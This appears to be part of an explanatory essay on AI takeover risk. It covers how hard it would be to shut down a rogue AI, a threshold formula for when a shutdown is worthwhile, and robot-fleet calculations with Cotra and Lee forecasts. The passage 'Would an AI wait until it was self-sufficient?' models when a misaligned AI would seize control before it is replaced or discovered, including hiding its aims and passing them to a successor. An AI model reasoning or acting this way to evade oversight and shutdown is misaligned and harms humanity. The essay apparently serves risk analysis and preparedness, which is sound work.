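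How well a shutdown would work depends on where the AI is running. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), an AI confined to data centres would be fairly simple to shut down, but it's unclear whether anyone could shut down one that had spread more widely. Vox reports that stopping a widely distributed AI might require shutting down large parts of the internet.

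In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer considered extreme measures of this kind: a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, and specialised AI to fight the rogue one. None was reliable, and all risked enormous damage, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

Cutting power to everyone could hurt people more than the AI. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could outlast the diesel generators at most hospitals. Governments would do better to cut off particular data centres, but they could do that only if they knew where the AI was and still controlled the equipment.

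Shutting AI down would also become more disruptive as it spread. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that once AI is part of power grids, communications and finance, it may be impossible to shut down without disrupting civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping one system doesn't necessarily stop the process it belongs to. For example, if an AI had already paid contractors to build a factory, they might finish the job after someone switched the AI off.

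A simple calculation shows how people could lose this leverage even if the switch still worked. Let *p* be the probability that an AI is taking over, *s* the chance that a shutdown would stop it, *H* the harm a takeover would do, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Shutting the AI down is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{sH}$$

The figures in the table are only illustrative.

| What AI runs | Cost of shutdown, as a share of takeover's harm | Chance it works | Confidence needed |
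|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly office work | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Much of business and transport | 5% | 70% | 7% |
| Power, hospitals, payments and defence | 30% | 40% | 75% |

Officials should act on a faint suspicion in the first case, but in the last they would need to be fairly sure, and an AI that hid its aims well might never give them enough evidence. Someone who expected a takeover to end in extinction would rate the harm much higher and act much sooner. But a government that had to turn off its own hospitals would probably want strong evidence first.

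Governments could make halting AI less disruptive by training people to run essential services without it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for building the legal and technical means to halt AI development before countries decide whether to use them. Preparation is at an early stage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

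### Would an AI wait until it was self-sufficient?

An AI that wanted control would usually have a better chance if it waited for more robots. But its developers might replace it or discover its aims in the meantime. If failure would cost it everything whenever it happened, it would do better to act now if

$$p_{\text{now}} > q \times p_{\text{later}}$$

where *q* is the chance that it survives undetected until later, and the other two terms are its chances of success now and later.

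Suppose an attempt would have a 5% chance of success now and an 80% chance in three years. If the AI had a 30% chance of being replaced or discovered each year, waiting would give it about a 27% chance of success, so waiting would be better. If the yearly risk were 70%, waiting would give it only about a 2% chance, so acting now would be better. The higher risk is plausible because AI companies release new models every few months, unless the AI can pass its aims on to its successor, as Agent-4 plans to. Early attempts would therefore probably come from AI systems that expected to be replaced or discovered soon, and most would fail. A failed attempt could still do great harm, but it would also warn people. An AI would have less reason to risk an attempt if it expected people to give it some of what it wanted.

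An AI that killed everyone would also not need to be fully self-sufficient on the first day. It would inherit the world's chips, spare parts and solar panels, and could use them while it built more robots. Suppose it needed five million robots, its fleet doubled every year, and 9% of its chips failed each year. If it started with 10,000 robots, it would need nine years, and only 43% of its chips would still work by then. If it started with a million, it would need a little over two years and still have about 80% of its chips. The nine-year estimate is optimistic, because 10,000 robots couldn't staff all the mines and factories needed to make more. So this kind of extinction might become possible a few years before AI could be self-sufficient, but probably not decades before.

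An AI might also accept depending on people permanently, if machines never became better or cheaper than people at some jobs. This dependence would protect the people it needed and those who fed and cared for them, but not necessarily anyone else. If it needed 20 million workers and each required ten other people to support them, it would depend on 220 million people, less than 3% of humanity. The rest would be safe only if the AI valued them, or if harming them would make the workers it needed stop cooperating.

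Based on Cotra's and Lee's forecasts, the table compares when AI might be able to rule through human workers with when it might be able to do without them. The dates are estimates of when AI could do each, not predictions that it will take over.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| AI could direct people who do the physical work | Early 2030s, when she expects it to beat experts at all remote computer work | Mid-2060s or earlier |
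| AI could do without people | More likely than not by 2036 | About 50% by 2076 |

Lee's slower forecast for robots puts the danger of extinction decades later, but it also leaves at least ten years in which an AI might rule through people before it could replace them. Cotra's forecast leaves only a few years. A longer period would give people more chances to use their leverage, if they hadn't already handed AI the police, the army and the power grid. Neither forecast gives a similar starting date for gradual disempowerment, because people could begin to lose influence as soon as employers and governments needed them less.
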